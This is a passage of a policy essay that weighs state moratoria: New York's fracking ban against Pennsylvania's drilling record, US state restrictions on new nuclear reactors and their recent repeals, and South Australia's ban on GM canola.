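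Even so, the industry's forecasts were far too high. One industry-style projection had shale gas supporting more than 160,000 jobs in Pennsylvania by 2015. *Unconventional Oil and Gas Development's Impact on State and Local Economies*, published in Choices, puts the effect at about 46,000 jobs between 2004 and 2013, including jobs in businesses that served the drillers and their workers.

Bartik and colleagues, who studied fracking areas across the country, were more positive. According to Princeton University's *Hydraulic Fracturing Negatively Impacts Infant Health* (2017), they found that average income rose by 7 percent, employment by 10 percent and house prices by 6 percent, and that the average household near a fracking site gained up to $1,900 a year. This is close to the house-price estimate from the border, although the two teams used different methods and studied different places.

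### What happened to health in Pennsylvania

The best-known study of fracking and newborns, Currie, Greenstone and Meckel (2017), covers 1.1 million Pennsylvania births from 2004 to 2013. It compares babies born near a drilling site with babies born farther away, before and after fracking began there. Babies whose mothers lived within about half a mile of a site were 25 percent more likely to weigh under 5.5 pounds. Between half a mile and two miles, the increase was a third to a half as large, according to EPIC's *Effect Of Fracturing On Low Birth Weight, County Fixed Effects*, a summary from Greenstone's energy institute at the University of Chicago. The study found no effect beyond two miles and could not determine whether the cause was polluted air, polluted water, chemicals on the site or traffic.

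Later studies also link drilling to worse birth outcomes, but the effects are smaller. *Public Health Effects of Fracking* (Orenstein, Schettler and Steingraber, 2026) summarizes a 2026 study of 19 states in which drilling reduced birth weight by 10 grams on average and raised the rate of low birth weight by 2 to 3 percent. The paper was written for a group that campaigns against fracking, but it also includes less alarming results. A 2025 analysis that pooled 24 studies found 7 percent more premature births near oil and gas sites, but no significant link to low birth weight or birth defects. The review *The human health effects of unconventional oil and gas development (UOGD)* includes a study by Ma and colleagues that found no effect on birth defects among 1.4 million Pennsylvania newborns.

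The border has been most useful for studying heart attacks. *Acute myocardial infarction associated with unconventional natural gas development* (Denham, Willis and colleagues, 2021) compared Pennsylvania and New York counties on the Marcellus Shale from 2005 to 2014. For each additional well per square mile, heart attack admissions rose by 26 percent among men aged 45 to 54 and by 24 percent among women aged 75 and over. Heart attack deaths among men in the same age group rose by 5 percent for every hundred wells in a county.

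*Hospitalisations for cardiovascular and respiratory disease among older adults* (Trickey, Chen and Sanghavi, 2023) used records from Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, to compare 36 ZIP codes in three drilled Pennsylvania counties with 60 in New York. By 2015 the Pennsylvania ZIP codes had 7.7 more heart attack admissions a year per 1,000 Medicare members than if their rate had followed New York's since 2009. The gap grew every year from 2012, even as drilling slowed, so the researchers suspected wells already in operation as well as new ones. They found no effect on strokes and no consistent effect on chronic lung disease.

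For comparison, the study used New York counties that don't touch the Pennsylvania border, because pollution could have drifted into those that do. But one of the counties it used is Tompkins, which is home to Cornell University and not much like rural Bradford County, Pennsylvania. When the study used the border counties instead, heart attacks still differed significantly between the states, but heart failure and other heart disease did not. Either Pennsylvania's pollution had reached the border counties, or some of the original difference had nothing to do with gas.

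The most alarming recent result concerns childhood cancer. Talbott, Arena and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative Exposure to Unconventional Natural Gas Development*, matched 498 young people with cancer in southwestern Pennsylvania to 498 without it. The odds of cancer were almost four times as high for those who had lived within half a mile of a well as for those with no well within five miles. Very few children lived within half a mile, so the true figure could be anywhere from 1.7 to 9.3 times. These cancers are rare, and at normal American rates a fourfold risk would mean roughly three extra cases a year among 10,000 children living that close. The earlier Pennsylvania study that found no rise in childhood cancer covered whole counties, so it could have missed a risk limited to the homes nearest wells.

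### A worked estimate for one county

Tioga County, New York, lies across the border from Bradford County. It has about 50,000 residents, some 20,000 households and 520 square miles of land. If companies had drilled it as densely as the Pennsylvania ZIP codes that Trickey's team studied, which had 1.13 wells per square mile in 2015, the county would have nearly 600 wells.

Suppose also that the wells would have affected its residents as Pennsylvania's wells affected people there, and that 19 percent of residents, or about 9,600 people, are on Medicare, the same share as in New York's border counties as a group. Applying the estimate from Denham's team requires the number of people in each age group, and 4,000 men aged 45 to 54 and 2,000 women aged 75 and over are reasonable round figures. It also requires treating the team's rates as quarterly, like its data, because they would be improbably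 low for a full year.

We can estimate the lost income by assuming that half of the households own a home with a private well and the gas rights beneath it, and that each of them would have gained the $1,649 a year from the house-price study. We could instead assume that every household would have gained the $1,900 that Bartik and colleagues found.

| Effect of drilling in one year | Calculation | Result |
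|---|---|---|
| Extra heart attack admissions, using Trickey and colleagues | 9,600 people × 7.7 per 1,000 | 74 (range 43 to 106) |
| Extra heart attack admissions, using Denham and colleagues | Two age groups × effect per well per square mile × 1.13 × 4 quarters | 14 |
| Income gained, using Boslett and colleagues | 10,000 homes × $1,649 | $16 million |
| Income gained, using Bartik and colleagues | 20,000 households × $1,900 | $38 million |

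On these assumptions, Tioga County gave up between $220,000 and $2.7 million for each heart attack admission it avoided. If one admission in ten would have ended in death, that is $2.2 million to $27 million per death avoided. American federal agencies usually value preventing a death at around $10 million, so the ban's benefits to the county could have been worth much more or much less than the money it gave up. Most of the uncertainty comes from the health estimates, which differ by a factor of five between two teams that studied the same border.

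Counting other health effects would shift the balance toward the ban, though perhaps not by much. If the county has 550 births a year and a tenth of the mothers would have lived within half a mile of a well, the Pennsylvania results imply about one more underweight baby a year among them. The totals may also count some harm twice, because house prices already reflect whatever harm buyers expected. Landowners would have received the royalties, while everyone living nearby would have faced the added risk of a heart attack.

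### Where the comparison is weakest

New York had poorer gas prospects than Pennsylvania, where the shale is thicker. When Boslett and colleagues included homes throughout their five counties, the estimated fall in home prices shrank from 23 percent to 10 percent. Companies might well have drilled New York's Tioga County less densely than Pennsylvania's Bradford County. Fewer wells would have meant less income and less illness, which would have changed the size of the gains and harms more than the balance between them. New York's stricter proposed rules might have changed that balance by reducing the harm from each well.

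Some effects of Pennsylvania's drilling reached New York. Cosgrove and colleagues found that Pennsylvania's gains in construction wages appeared only when they left out the neighboring New York counties, which suggests that those counties got some of the work. New Yorkers also bore some of the costs. *Shale gas transmission and housing prices* (Boslett and Hill, 2019) found that homes within three kilometers of a proposed pipeline for Pennsylvania gas lost 9 percent of their value, about $12,000, after the announcement. These spillovers make the two sides of the border look more alike, so the border studies may understate both the benefits and the harms of drilling.

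It is harder to know whether the ban reduced drilling or just moved it. If companies drilled extra wells in Pennsylvania with rigs they would have used in New York, Pennsylvanians got the pollution and the royalties instead. Boslett and colleagues argue that Pennsylvania's boom was already so fast that New York's absence made no difference to it, but they assumed this for their comparison and did not measure it. If they are right, the ban did not shift the harm to Pennsylvania. The ban also did not directly stop New Yorkers from burning gas from other states. They benefited from the lower prices that fracking brought, while the emissions from producing the gas occurred elsewhere.

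### An undrilled comparison group

Keeping drillers out of New York made better studies possible than those its health department had in 2014. With data from Pennsylvania alone, researchers could show that people near wells were sicker than people farther away, but those groups may differ in income, work or health for other reasons. New York gave researchers a comparison group of whole counties above the same shale where nobody had drilled, which they could track through house sales, payroll data and hospital records.

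Nobody planned this comparison, and it depended on the moratorium lasting. If officials had allowed the limited drilling they were considering in 2012, Trickey and colleagues would have lost part of their comparison group just as the gap in heart attacks was opening. The undrilled counties will become more useful over time, particularly for studying cancers that take decades to appear. But if Pennsylvania had also imposed a moratorium, neither state would have learned much about how fracking affects people who live nearby.

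## What were the nuclear moratoria waiting for, and why are states repealing them?

New York's fracking pause lasted until the state's own agencies finished their review. California's moratorium on new nuclear plants, in place since 1976, lasts until the federal government approves a permanent way to dispose of nuclear waste. Several other states set a similar condition. The country still has no permanent disposal site, and the states that have lifted their moratoria since 2016 did so without one.

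### California's condition

Reactor operators periodically replace the uranium fuel, and the spent fuel stays radioactive for thousands of years. Early plants had only small storage pools because engineers expected to ship the spent fuel away for reprocessing, which recovers usable uranium and plutonium. But commercial reprocessing never became established in the United States, so the pools began to fill up.

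In 1974 California set up an energy commission that must certify a power plant before a utility can build it. Opponents of nuclear power then put Proposition 15 on the ballot for June 1976. According to *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative*, the measure could have stopped construction of new plants after June 1979 and made existing plants cut their output in stages until they closed in 1987. Just before the vote, Governor Jerry Brown signed three milder laws that would take effect only if Proposition 15 failed. Most utilities supported these laws, hoping to defeat the proposition, according to the historical note in San Diego State University's *San Diego Gas and Electric, Sundesert Nuclear Power Plant Collection*. Voters rejected Proposition 15, so the milder laws took effect.

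The most important provision, section 25524.2 of the state's Public Resources Code, concerns high-level waste, which includes spent fuel. Before certifying a new plant, the energy commission must find that a demonstrated means of permanently disposing of this waste exists and that the responsible federal agency has approved it. The commission then reports to the legislature and waits 100 legislative days, during which either house can reject the finding. If the commission repeats its finding after a rejection, the legislature has another 100 days to overrule it by statute. Meanwhile the commission can process applications but cannot certify a plant. The text in LegalFix's *Section 25524.2* exempts four reactors that were already under construction, two at Diablo Canyon and two at San Onofre.

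Supporters of California's law think the state was right to want a solution to the waste problem before plants were built. Sierra Club's *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (2026) recalls that federal officials had promised a solution soon and had let utilities start building on the basis of that promise.

### Why nobody has met it

The California Energy Commission reported in January 1978 that it could not make the finding. Three utilities asked it to reconsider, and it refused in March. *California Energy Commission Order Denying Petition Relating to Nuclear Reprocessing and Waste* (Ryan, 1978) forwarded the order to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In the order, California's commissioners described their January finding as advisory and promised to keep the question under review. The legislature had asked for the finding by a fixed date to help decide whether to exempt a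 particular plant.

They expected to revisit it fairly soon. The order listed the federal work they were watching, including disposal standards from the Environmental Protection Agency and design criteria for a repository, both due by 1979. It also mentioned the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an experimental underground facility planned for New Mexico. That plant eventually opened, but it does not take spent fuel from power plants. It has taken contaminated clothing, tools and debris from a research site near San Francisco for permanent disposal, according to the California Energy Commission's *Nuclear Power Reactors in California* (2020).

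In 1982 Congress passed a law that scheduled a nuclear waste repository to be built by 1998. It directed the Energy Department in 1987 to study Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and the federal government chose the site in 2002. Nevada fought the project, and Congress withdrew the funding in 2011, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Moratoriums 101*. KQED judged in *California's Nuclear Burden* (2011) that the country was farther from having a repository than it had been in 1998. Yucca Mountain was still the only site Congress had authorized for consideration in 2021, but it had no funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2021).

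California could do little about any of this. Federal officials needed a place that would accept the waste, and Nevadans had no reason to care whether San Diego got a reactor. The California Energy Commission's later work dealt more with the consequences of the delay. Its *AB1632 Report*, for example, examined the cost and land-use effects of waste building up at the state's plants. In 2020 the commission still listed the moratorium as in force and said operators were keeping spent fuel at reactor sites until a permanent option became available.

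The condition is also open to interpretation. The statute requires the federal government to have approved a demonstrated "technology or means" of disposal, which need not be a working repository. *Statement in Support of the Sundesert Nuclear Power Plant* (1978), a draft letter to legislators from February of that year, argued that the condition had in substance been met. It cited a study by the American Physical Society, which had concluded that remaining doubts about the best disposal method did not justify delaying new plants. The commission did not accept this argument. No federal agency had approved a disposal method, even if experts may have known how to bury the waste.

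In April 1982 the Senate adopted, without debate, an amendment by Senator James McClure stating that the new waste law satisfied any legal requirement for an approved disposal technology. Witnesses at House hearings urged Congress to drop the amendment because it would affect the utilities' pending lawsuit against California, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). The House left it out. The amendment might have legally satisfied California's condition before anyone had buried any spent fuel.

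### What other states required

The U.S. Department of Energy's *What Is a Nuclear Moratorium?* (2024) counts 16 states that have restricted new reactors since the 1970s, including three with partial restrictions. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance counts 14. The restrictions vary considerably, and some states combine several. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, lists eight states that still have statewide restrictions.

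| State | What a new nuclear plant needs |
|---|---|
| California | A demonstrated and federally approved means of waste disposal |
| Oregon | A federal waste repository and approval in a statewide vote |
| Maine | Approval in a statewide vote, state certification of the disposal method, and a repository in operation by the time the plant is finished |
| Massachusetts | Approval in a statewide vote, then certification by the legislature that a federally approved disposal method and plans for emergencies and decommissioning exist |
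| Rhode Island, Vermont | Approval by the legislature |
| Hawaii | A two-thirds vote in both houses of the legislature |
| Minnesota | Nothing would suffice, because the state prohibits new plants |

People easily confuse a moratorium with a ban, as they have with Minnesota's 32-year-old law on new nuclear plants. The Nuclear Energy Institute describes the law as a moratorium until there is a federal disposal facility. The U.S. Department of Energy describes it as an outright ban, which is closer to the statute, because the statute simply bars the state's utilities commission from approving a new nuclear plant.

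Rhode Island and Vermont have much weaker restrictions. Their legislatures can approve a plant without repealing anything, and a legislature that wanted one could change an ordinary statute anyway. Hawaii's rule is harder to change because it is in the state constitution. Oregon and Maine have the most demanding rules, since a utility would have to persuade voters and also wait for a repository it cannot build.

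None of these laws closes existing plants. Illinois had a moratorium from the late 1980s but kept running 11 reactors, more than any other state. New Jersey gets over 40 percent of its electricity from two nuclear plants, although a 1973 coastal development law prevented it from approving more.

### The Sundesert project

The strongest evidence that California's law stopped a reactor comes from Sundesert, a plant that San Diego Gas & Electric wanted to build near Blythe, by the Arizona border. The utility began planning it in 1972 and bought the land in 1975. In February 1976, a few months before Brown signed the moratorium, it filed its first notice with the energy commission, proposing two 950-megawatt reactors that would open in 1985 and 1988 and cost about $3 billion. San Diego Gas & Electric owned half, and several public agencies and cities owned the rest.

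The law exempted only Diablo Canyon and San Onofre, so Sundesert needed its own exemption, and an assemblyman introduced a bill for one in 1977. That December the energy commission gave the project preliminary approval, but cut it to one reactor and, according to *California's N-power fate turns on Sundesert outcome*, attached 49 conditions. A month later the commission issued its negative finding on waste and advised the legislature against an exemption. San Diego State University notes that the commissioners opposed the exemption because of the waste problem common to all nuclear plants, not because of a flaw in Sundesert.

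The state Senate voted 21 to 10 for the exemption. An Assembly committee then rejected it nine to four, Hutchison reported in *California may drop nuclear-power plans* (May 1978). The utility had already spent about $100 million, and the project was effectively dead.

The moratorium was the immediate cause, but Sundesert had other problems. Hutchison reported that critics thought the plant cost more than its sponsors could afford. They also objected to the financing plan, which would have raised customers' rates years before the plant produced any electricity. Utilities had already abandoned at least three other nuclear projects in the state because of earthquake faults. In another county, more than two thirds of voters had opposed a plant that would have served two million people.

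The utility's next decision also suggests that the law was not the only obstacle. A federal trial court struck down the moratorium in 1979, in a ruling covered by the Environmental Law Reporter, and another did the same in 1980. San Diego Gas & Electric withdrew its federal application for Sundesert in September 1980 instead of trying to revive the project, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Notice of Withdrawal of Application for Construction Permits* (1981). This is not conclusive, because California was appealing and a cautious utility might not have wanted to risk a reversal. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had also made it harder to win support for nuclear projects.

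### Would California have built more reactors anyway?

Utilities stopped building reactors almost everywhere at about the same time. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* reports that no American utility began construction of a new reactor between 1977 and 2013, mainly because gas plants looked cheaper and earlier nuclear projects had run late. Global Energy Monitor's *U.S. nuclear power cancellations outpace existing and future capacity* counts 172 gigawatts of canceled nuclear projects, compared with 130 gigawatts for all the country's operating, retired and planned reactors combined. Sundesert's two reactors would have made up about 1 percent of the canceled capacity.

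Many of the cancellations were in states without moratoria. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Canceled Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors* includes two 1,150-megawatt reactors at Allens Creek, Texas, which Houston's power company canceled in 1976 and 1982, and the Bailly reactor in Indiana, canceled in 1981. Neither state is among the 16 on the U.S. Department of Energy's list. Even without the state's law, California utilities would have faced the same high costs as those in Texas, along with more earthquake faults and more organized opposition.

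In the utilities' lawsuit, however, the trial judge found that the moratorium had made further investment in nuclear plants "an unreasonable risk", and that the companies would revive their plans if he struck it down. But the companies had to show that the law was hurting them to sue, so they had a reason to emphasize those plans. California's law probably prevented one or two reactors at most, and its only effect may have been to end Sundesert a few years before its costs would have.

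The four reactors exempted from the law opened between 1983 and 1986 and added about 4,300 megawatts, so California's nuclear capacity roughly quadrupled in the decade after the state adopted its moratorium. It later fell for reasons unrelated to the law. Voters closed Rancho Seco, near Sacramento, in a 1989 referendum. The owners of the first San Onofre reactor retired it in 1992 rather than spend $125 million on modifications, and the other two San Onofre reactors never reopened after their new steam generators wore out in early 2012.

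A moratorium has little effect until someone wants to build. In 1988 the president of California's utilities commission said in a speech that the state would not license even a new and possibly safer type of reactor, then still under development, until the country had solved its waste problem (Los Angeles Times, *PUC Chief Puts Gas-Cooled Reactors on the Back Burner*). If smaller reactors become affordable in the 2030s, California's law could block projects that utilities want, perhaps for the first time since Sundesert.

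### Why states may object to the cost but not the danger

Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison had sued in 1978, arguing that federal law preempted the moratorium. They won in the trial court and lost on appeal, and in April 1983 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for California. An editors' note to *California Need Not Go Nuclear* (Tarlock, 1983) said the ruling surprised many observers because the Court usually sided with the industry and its federal regulator.

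In his opinion, Justice Byron White traced the split between federal control of safety and state control of power supply to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The federal government regulates how companies build and run reactors, and states decide what kind of plant to allow and where. A state can therefore refuse a reactor because it might be a bad investment. White wrote that a moratorium "grounded in safety concerns" would be invalid, even if it had the same effect.

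The case then depended on why California had passed its law. A state Assembly committee had written in 1976 that the waste problem was "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related". It reasoned that if utilities had nowhere to send spent fuel, their storage pools would fill up and they might have to shut down reactors that customers were still paying for. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment also warned in 1982 that some reactors might have to close by the mid-1990s unless utilities found more storage space.

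The utilities had good replies. One was that the moratorium would end once an approved disposal method existed, however much it cost, which seemed odd for a law about costs. White answered that nobody could estimate the cost until the federal government had chosen a method. Another was that the law had grown out of Proposition 15, which was openly about danger to California's people and land. White answered that voters had rejected Proposition 15 and that legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons. He added that there was little point in searching for California's true motive, because the state could have turned down every reactor individually on economic grounds.

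The utilities' other argument was that California was contradicting the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1977 decision to keep licensing reactors despite the lack of a repository. White found no conflict, because the commission had decided only that it was safe to go ahead, not that it was financially wise.

California's economic explanation was probably incomplete. According to San Diego State University, the energy commission's 1978 report called nuclear plants unsafe because operators had no way to dispose of the waste, and the Assembly committee that rejected Sundesert worried about the dangers of storing it. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice Stevens, agreed with the result but thought states should also be free to ban new reactors for safety reasons. If they aren't, officials who fear an accident have to justify a ban on economic grounds.

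About 30 other states had supported California. Many had no moratoria of their own but had a broader interest in keeping control over their power supplies. The Christian Science Monitor's *Court upholds state A-plant bans* predicted that the ruling could bring the nuclear industry almost to a standstill. A New York Times headline the following week, cited in *States in Energy Regulation* (1983), read "Little Effect Seen From Reactor Ban". The Times was closer, since the industry was already no longer starting new plants.

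### Virginia's uranium moratorium

The Court considered motive again in a case about uranium mining in Virginia. The state has the country's largest known uranium deposit, at Coles Hill, and has had a moratorium on mining it since the early 1980s. Virginia will not accept applications until its legislature sets up a permitting program. Unlike California's condition, this one is entirely within the state's control, but it has lasted almost as long.

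Virginia also had outside experts study uranium mining. A National Academies committee reported in 2011 that the state would face major obstacles before it could regulate the mining safely. The committee did not recommend whether to keep the moratorium, and the legislature kept it.

The company that wanted to mine the deposit sued. It argued that Virginia was really worried about radiation, which only the federal government may regulate. The company lost 6–3 at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019). The six justices in the majority agreed that the Atomic Energy Act gives the Nuclear Regulatory Commission authority over uranium only after it leaves the ground, so Virginia could ban mining on private land for any reason.

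The six justices who upheld Virginia's ban disagreed about how much a state's motives should matter in other cases. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for three of them, thought courts should generally look at what a state did and not at why. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the other three, thought this went further than the case required. She thought the Court was right to ask about California's motives in 1983, because federal law closely regulates reactor construction. Chief Justice John Roberts and the other two dissenters would have considered Virginia's motives and struck down its ban, according to SCOTUSblog.

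The 1983 rule therefore still applies to reactors. Gorsuch distinguished mining from building a nuclear plant and did not ask the Court to overrule the earlier case. A state defending a reactor moratorium still needs an economic reason for it, while a state that bans uranium mining does not.

### The repeals

Wisconsin was the first state to repeal its moratorium, in 2016. Kentucky followed in 2017, Montana in 2021 and West Virginia in 2022. Connecticut made an exception in 2022 for new reactors at its one operating plant, and in 2025 let other towns volunteer to host advanced reactors if local voters agree.

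Illinois lifted its moratorium in two steps. In August 2023 Governor J. B. Pritzker vetoed a bill to lift it, warning that large reactors were so expensive that electricity customers would have to bail them out. Later that year he signed a narrower law allowing reactors of up to 300 megawatts. In January 2026 he signed a broad energy law that removed the size limit from June 1. Nuclear News' *Illinois lifts moratorium on new large nuclear reactors* (2026) reports that the 2026 law passed the state Senate 37 to 22 and the House 70 to 37.

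New Jersey followed in April 2026. Its 1973 law had required a waste disposal method that met the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's standards, and no project could satisfy it. The state can now approve a plant if the operator will store its waste safely under federal rules, according to Nuclear News' *New Jersey moves on from de facto nuclear moratorium* (2026). This small change in wording has a large effect because operators across the country already store spent fuel under those rules. Kentucky had also dropped its requirement for a permanent disposal plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause* (2026).

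*States Are Lifting Bans On Nuclear Power* (Kaufman, 2026) reported that legislators in California, Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont were considering bills in March 2026 to lift their states' restrictions. The Nuclear Energy Institute's list of completed repeals includes New Jersey's but none from these four states. The governors of all six New England states said the same month that they wanted to explore advanced reactors, though four of the six states still had restrictions.

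California's law is the most disputed. The Independent Institute's *Ensuring Power Reliability in California* (2026) calls for repeal on the grounds that the state needs more reliable power. The Sierra Club wants to keep the law because the promised disposal site still does not exist.

The trend is not uniform. Hawaii studied the question and concluded in December 2025 that it should keep its restriction. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul recently raised the state's target for nuclear power from one gigawatt to five. State Senator Kevin Parker, who chairs the Senate's energy committee, responded to the growing interest by planning a bill for a two-year moratorium on nuclear projects. Most of the older moratoria had no fixed length. New York already forbids new reactors on most of Long Island but has no statewide moratorium.

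### Did anyone solve the waste problem?

The United States still has no permanent disposal site for spent fuel. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which supports repeal, acknowledges this and argues that temporary storage is safe and well regulated. The country had about 8,000 metric tons of spent fuel when the Supreme Court ruled in 1983. In 2011, KQED reported that Illinois alone had more than that.

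However, utilities found a way around the storage problem that California had described in court, and the feared wave of shutdowns did not happen. When their pools filled up, they moved older fuel into dry casks, sealed containers that need no water to cool them. The California Energy Commission reports that federal regulators consider the casks at the closed Humboldt Bay plant safe for at least 60 years beyond their license. The owners of San Onofre plan to keep their casks on site indefinitely.

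Whether California's moratorium is still justified depends on the reason for it. If the state was worried that full spent-fuel pools would force reactors to close, as its lawyers argued, dry casks have removed most of the justification. But if the concern was leaving dangerous material to future generations, California has as much reason to wait as it did in 1976, and it now has more waste. New Jersey's new law fits the first view, since under it safe storage is enough for now and disposal can wait.

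Operators were using dry casks long before 2016, though, so better storage does not explain the timing of the repeals. Demand for electricity explains more, at least in the most recent cases. New Jersey's legislators wrote in their bill that demand on the regional grid was growing at an unprecedented rate while new supply was constrained. They added that the payments that keep enough power plants available had reached record highs. Governor Mikie Sherrill presented repeal as a way to lower electricity bills.

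Pritzker had objected to large reactors because of their cost, but within two and a half years he was promoting them as part of a plan to lower prices. Nothing important had changed about nuclear waste in that time, but Illinois expected to need more power, and legislators were looking for almost any way to get it.

The earlier repeals had more to do with climate policy and jobs. The U.S. Department of Energy reports that governors and legislators cited both, and that some states hoped new reactors would replace retiring coal plants and keep their workers employed. This fits the repeals in Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia, all coal-mining states. Support for nuclear power had also recovered since Three Mile Island, so repeal was less politically risky than it would have been in the 1980s.

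### Has a repeal led to a reactor?

No new power reactor has opened in any of the states that repealed their moratoria. Illinois and New Jersey repealed theirs only a few months ago, but Wisconsin did so ten years ago. Vogtle 3 and 4, completed in 2024, were the first reactors that an American company had started and finished in more than three decades. They are in Georgia, which never had a moratorium. The two advanced reactor projects that the U.S. Department of Energy has backed with a combined $2.5 billion are in Wyoming and Texas, which did not have one either.

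The repeals may still matter, because companies need years to plan, license and build a plant, and some would not consider a state where building one was illegal. New Jersey has set up a task force to work on the obstacles that remain after repeal, which are financing, supply chains, training and permits. Its members face the same difficulty as utilities in Texas and Indiana around 1980, which could legally build reactors but decided not to because of the costs.

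## Did state and regional bans on genetically modified crops pay off?

Australian states that paused GM canola were in much the same legal position as California with its reactors. The national government had decided that the crop was safe, so the states needed an economic reason to object. They argued that their farmers might lose customers if the crop was grown there. A 2019 review checked this claim against prices and exports for South Australia. It found little sign that the state's ban had helped farmers sell their grain, though going without the crop had not cost them much either.

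### Why the states argued about marketing

Processors crush canola seed to make cooking oil, margarine and animal feed. In 2003 Australia's Gene Technology Regulator approved two types of GM canola that survive weedkillers. According to the regulator's *Snapshot of Genetically Modified (GM) Canola in Australia* (2025), the risk analysis had found them no more dangerous to health or the environment than ordinary canola.

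The national law did not cover trade. A 2003 policy principle let states set aside areas for GM or non-GM crops, but only for marketing purposes, according to *Genetically modified crops* by South Australia's Department of Primary Industries and Regions (PIRSA). Most states then passed moratoria to give themselves time to study the markets. Queensland did not, and has allowed GM canola since 2003.

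The worry about markets was reasonable, because importing countries were wary of GM grain and Australian grain handlers had not yet shown that they could keep GM and conventional canola apart. *From convention to innovation* reports that the European Union halted its rice trade with the United States in 2006 after finding traces of a GM variety, and that Japan suspended imports of American wheat in 2013 for a similar reason. However, those GM varieties were unapproved, so the incidents are weaker evidence about an approved crop like GM canola.

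South Australia had something close to a condition for ending its moratorium. In 2003 a parliamentary committee recommended allowing GM crops once the industry could guarantee coexistence with non-GM crops through "rigorous and cost-effective segregation". In 2007 the state's advisory committee recommended that the government lift the moratorium everywhere except Kangaroo Island. The government kept the moratorium anyway and later extended it to 2025.

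South Australia's ban benefited its farmers only if buyers paid more, or bought more, because the whole state was GM-free. Buyers pay more for non-GM canola than for GM canola, but this alone does not justify a ban. Farmers in Western Australia, where both are legal, can also get the higher price by growing non-GM canola, as long as grain handlers keep the two apart.

### How Anderson estimated the cost

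South Australia's Liberal Party promised an independent review of the state's GM crop moratorium before it won the 2018 state election, and later gave the job to Kym Anderson, an economist at the University of Adelaide. Anderson (2019), in *Independent Review of the South Australian GM Food Crop Moratorium*, compared Monsanto's GM canola, Roundup Ready, with the conventionally bred canola that most South Australian farmers grew, which tolerates a different group of weedkillers, the triazines.

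For each, Anderson estimated what a farmer would earn per hectare in 2018 after subtracting the costs that differ between them. All amounts in this section are in Australian dollars unless otherwise stated.

| Per hectare | Non-GM canola | GM canola |
|---|---|---|
| Price per tonne | $526.00 | $500.00 |
| Yield | 1.35 tonnes | 1.50 tonnes |
| Income | $710.10 | $750.00 |
| Seed | $64.50 | $50.00 |
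| Technology fee to the seed company | none | $16.00 |
| Weed control | $101.15 | $78.50 |
| Freight | $33.75 | $56.25 |
| Research levy | $7.10 | $7.50 |
| Income after these costs | $503.60 | $541.75 |

The GM crop was about $38 more profitable. It yielded more and needed less spending on weed control, but it sold for a lower price, and farmers would have had to truck it farther because fewer depots would accept it.

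Anderson then assumed that farmers would have gradually increased GM varieties to 10 percent of the state's 225,000 hectares of canola over five years, roughly their share in Victoria and New South Wales. That adds up to 292,500 hectares of GM canola over the 15 harvests from 2004 to 2018. At $38 a hectare, farmers lost about $11 million.

The review's higher estimate, $33 million, uses a lower yield for non-GM canola of 1.2 tonnes per hectare, South Australia's average since 2004. This triples the GM advantage to $113 per hectare. But Anderson derived the GM yield of 1.5 tonnes from national averages for 2011 to 2017 and from trial plots in Victoria, so the GM advantage includes any effect of different soil, rainfall or years. Anderson calls this yield gap an upper bound in one place and "more-realistic" in another. The first description seems right, and $11 million is the better-supported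 figure. The state government's summary, PIRSA's *Reviews and consultation of GM crops*, gives only the $33 million figure.

The $38 does not look inflated. *Farm income and production impacts from the use of genetically modified (GM)* puts the average gain in Australia at US$38, which was worth more than A$38. *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024*, an update of the same work, gives US$46 to US$64 for the United States, Australia and Canada.

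Anderson left some effects out of the total. Growing GM canola can leave fewer weeds in a field for the next year's crop, which might have been worth another $300,000 to $900,000 a year to the state's farmers. Keeping GM and non-GM canola apart might have cost up to $300,000 a year. South Australia also banned the transport of GM crops, so companies could not truck GM seed across the state to Western Australia.

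The review also argues that the moratorium drove away research, because companies had little reason to develop varieties that local farmers could not plant. For instance, Bayer opened a $14 million breeding center in Victoria in 2014, while funding for a plant genomics center at the University of Adelaide shrank. The reasoning is plausible, but Anderson did not estimate how much research the state would have attracted without the moratorium.

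Even the $33 million averages only $2.2 million a year, in a state whose farms produced $5.3 billion of goods in 2016–17. Canola made up about 3 percent of that output.

### Did buyers pay more for grain from a GM-free state?

Anderson looked first at exports to the European Union, which has some of the strictest rules on GM imports. From 2012 to 2017, South Australia sent 72 percent of its exported canola there, compared with 71 percent for Western Australia and 69 percent for New South Wales, which both grew GM canola. Victoria's share was only 56 percent, which the review includes in a table but does not discuss. The gap is probably not significant, since South Australia's own share varied between 42 and 96 percent in those six years. Western Australia is also the more useful comparison, because its farmers had taken up GM canola fastest.

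To assess prices, Anderson relied on an industry-funded 2018 study by the market analysts Mercado. It compared what farmers received for wheat, barley and canola at the main ports of South Australia, Victoria and Western Australia. South Australian farmers got no more than the others and, if anything, slightly less.

This comparison could easily have missed a premium large enough to pay for the ban, because port prices also depend on freight, grain quality and local demand. South Australia grew roughly 270,000 tonnes of canola a year, so an extra $3 a tonne, or about half a percent, would have covered Anderson's lower estimate of the ban's cost, and about $8 a tonne would have covered the higher one.

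Buyers probably had little reason to pay even that much, however. No Australian state grew GM wheat or barley commercially, so South Australia's crops of these grains were no more GM-free than other states'. Buyers who wanted non-GM canola could get it from Western Australia. The price data do not rule out a premium, but the state had claimed one for 15 years without good evidence.

The review has less evidence on branded food. In a survey of 20 South Australian food companies, nine made non-GM claims on their labels. They could probably have kept making those claims without the moratorium by buying segregated grain. A wine industry group told Anderson that the moratorium improved the image of the state's wine, but did not estimate how much that was worth. Anderson did not try to measure the value of a "clean and green" reputation to wineries or tourism.

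### The exception on Kangaroo Island

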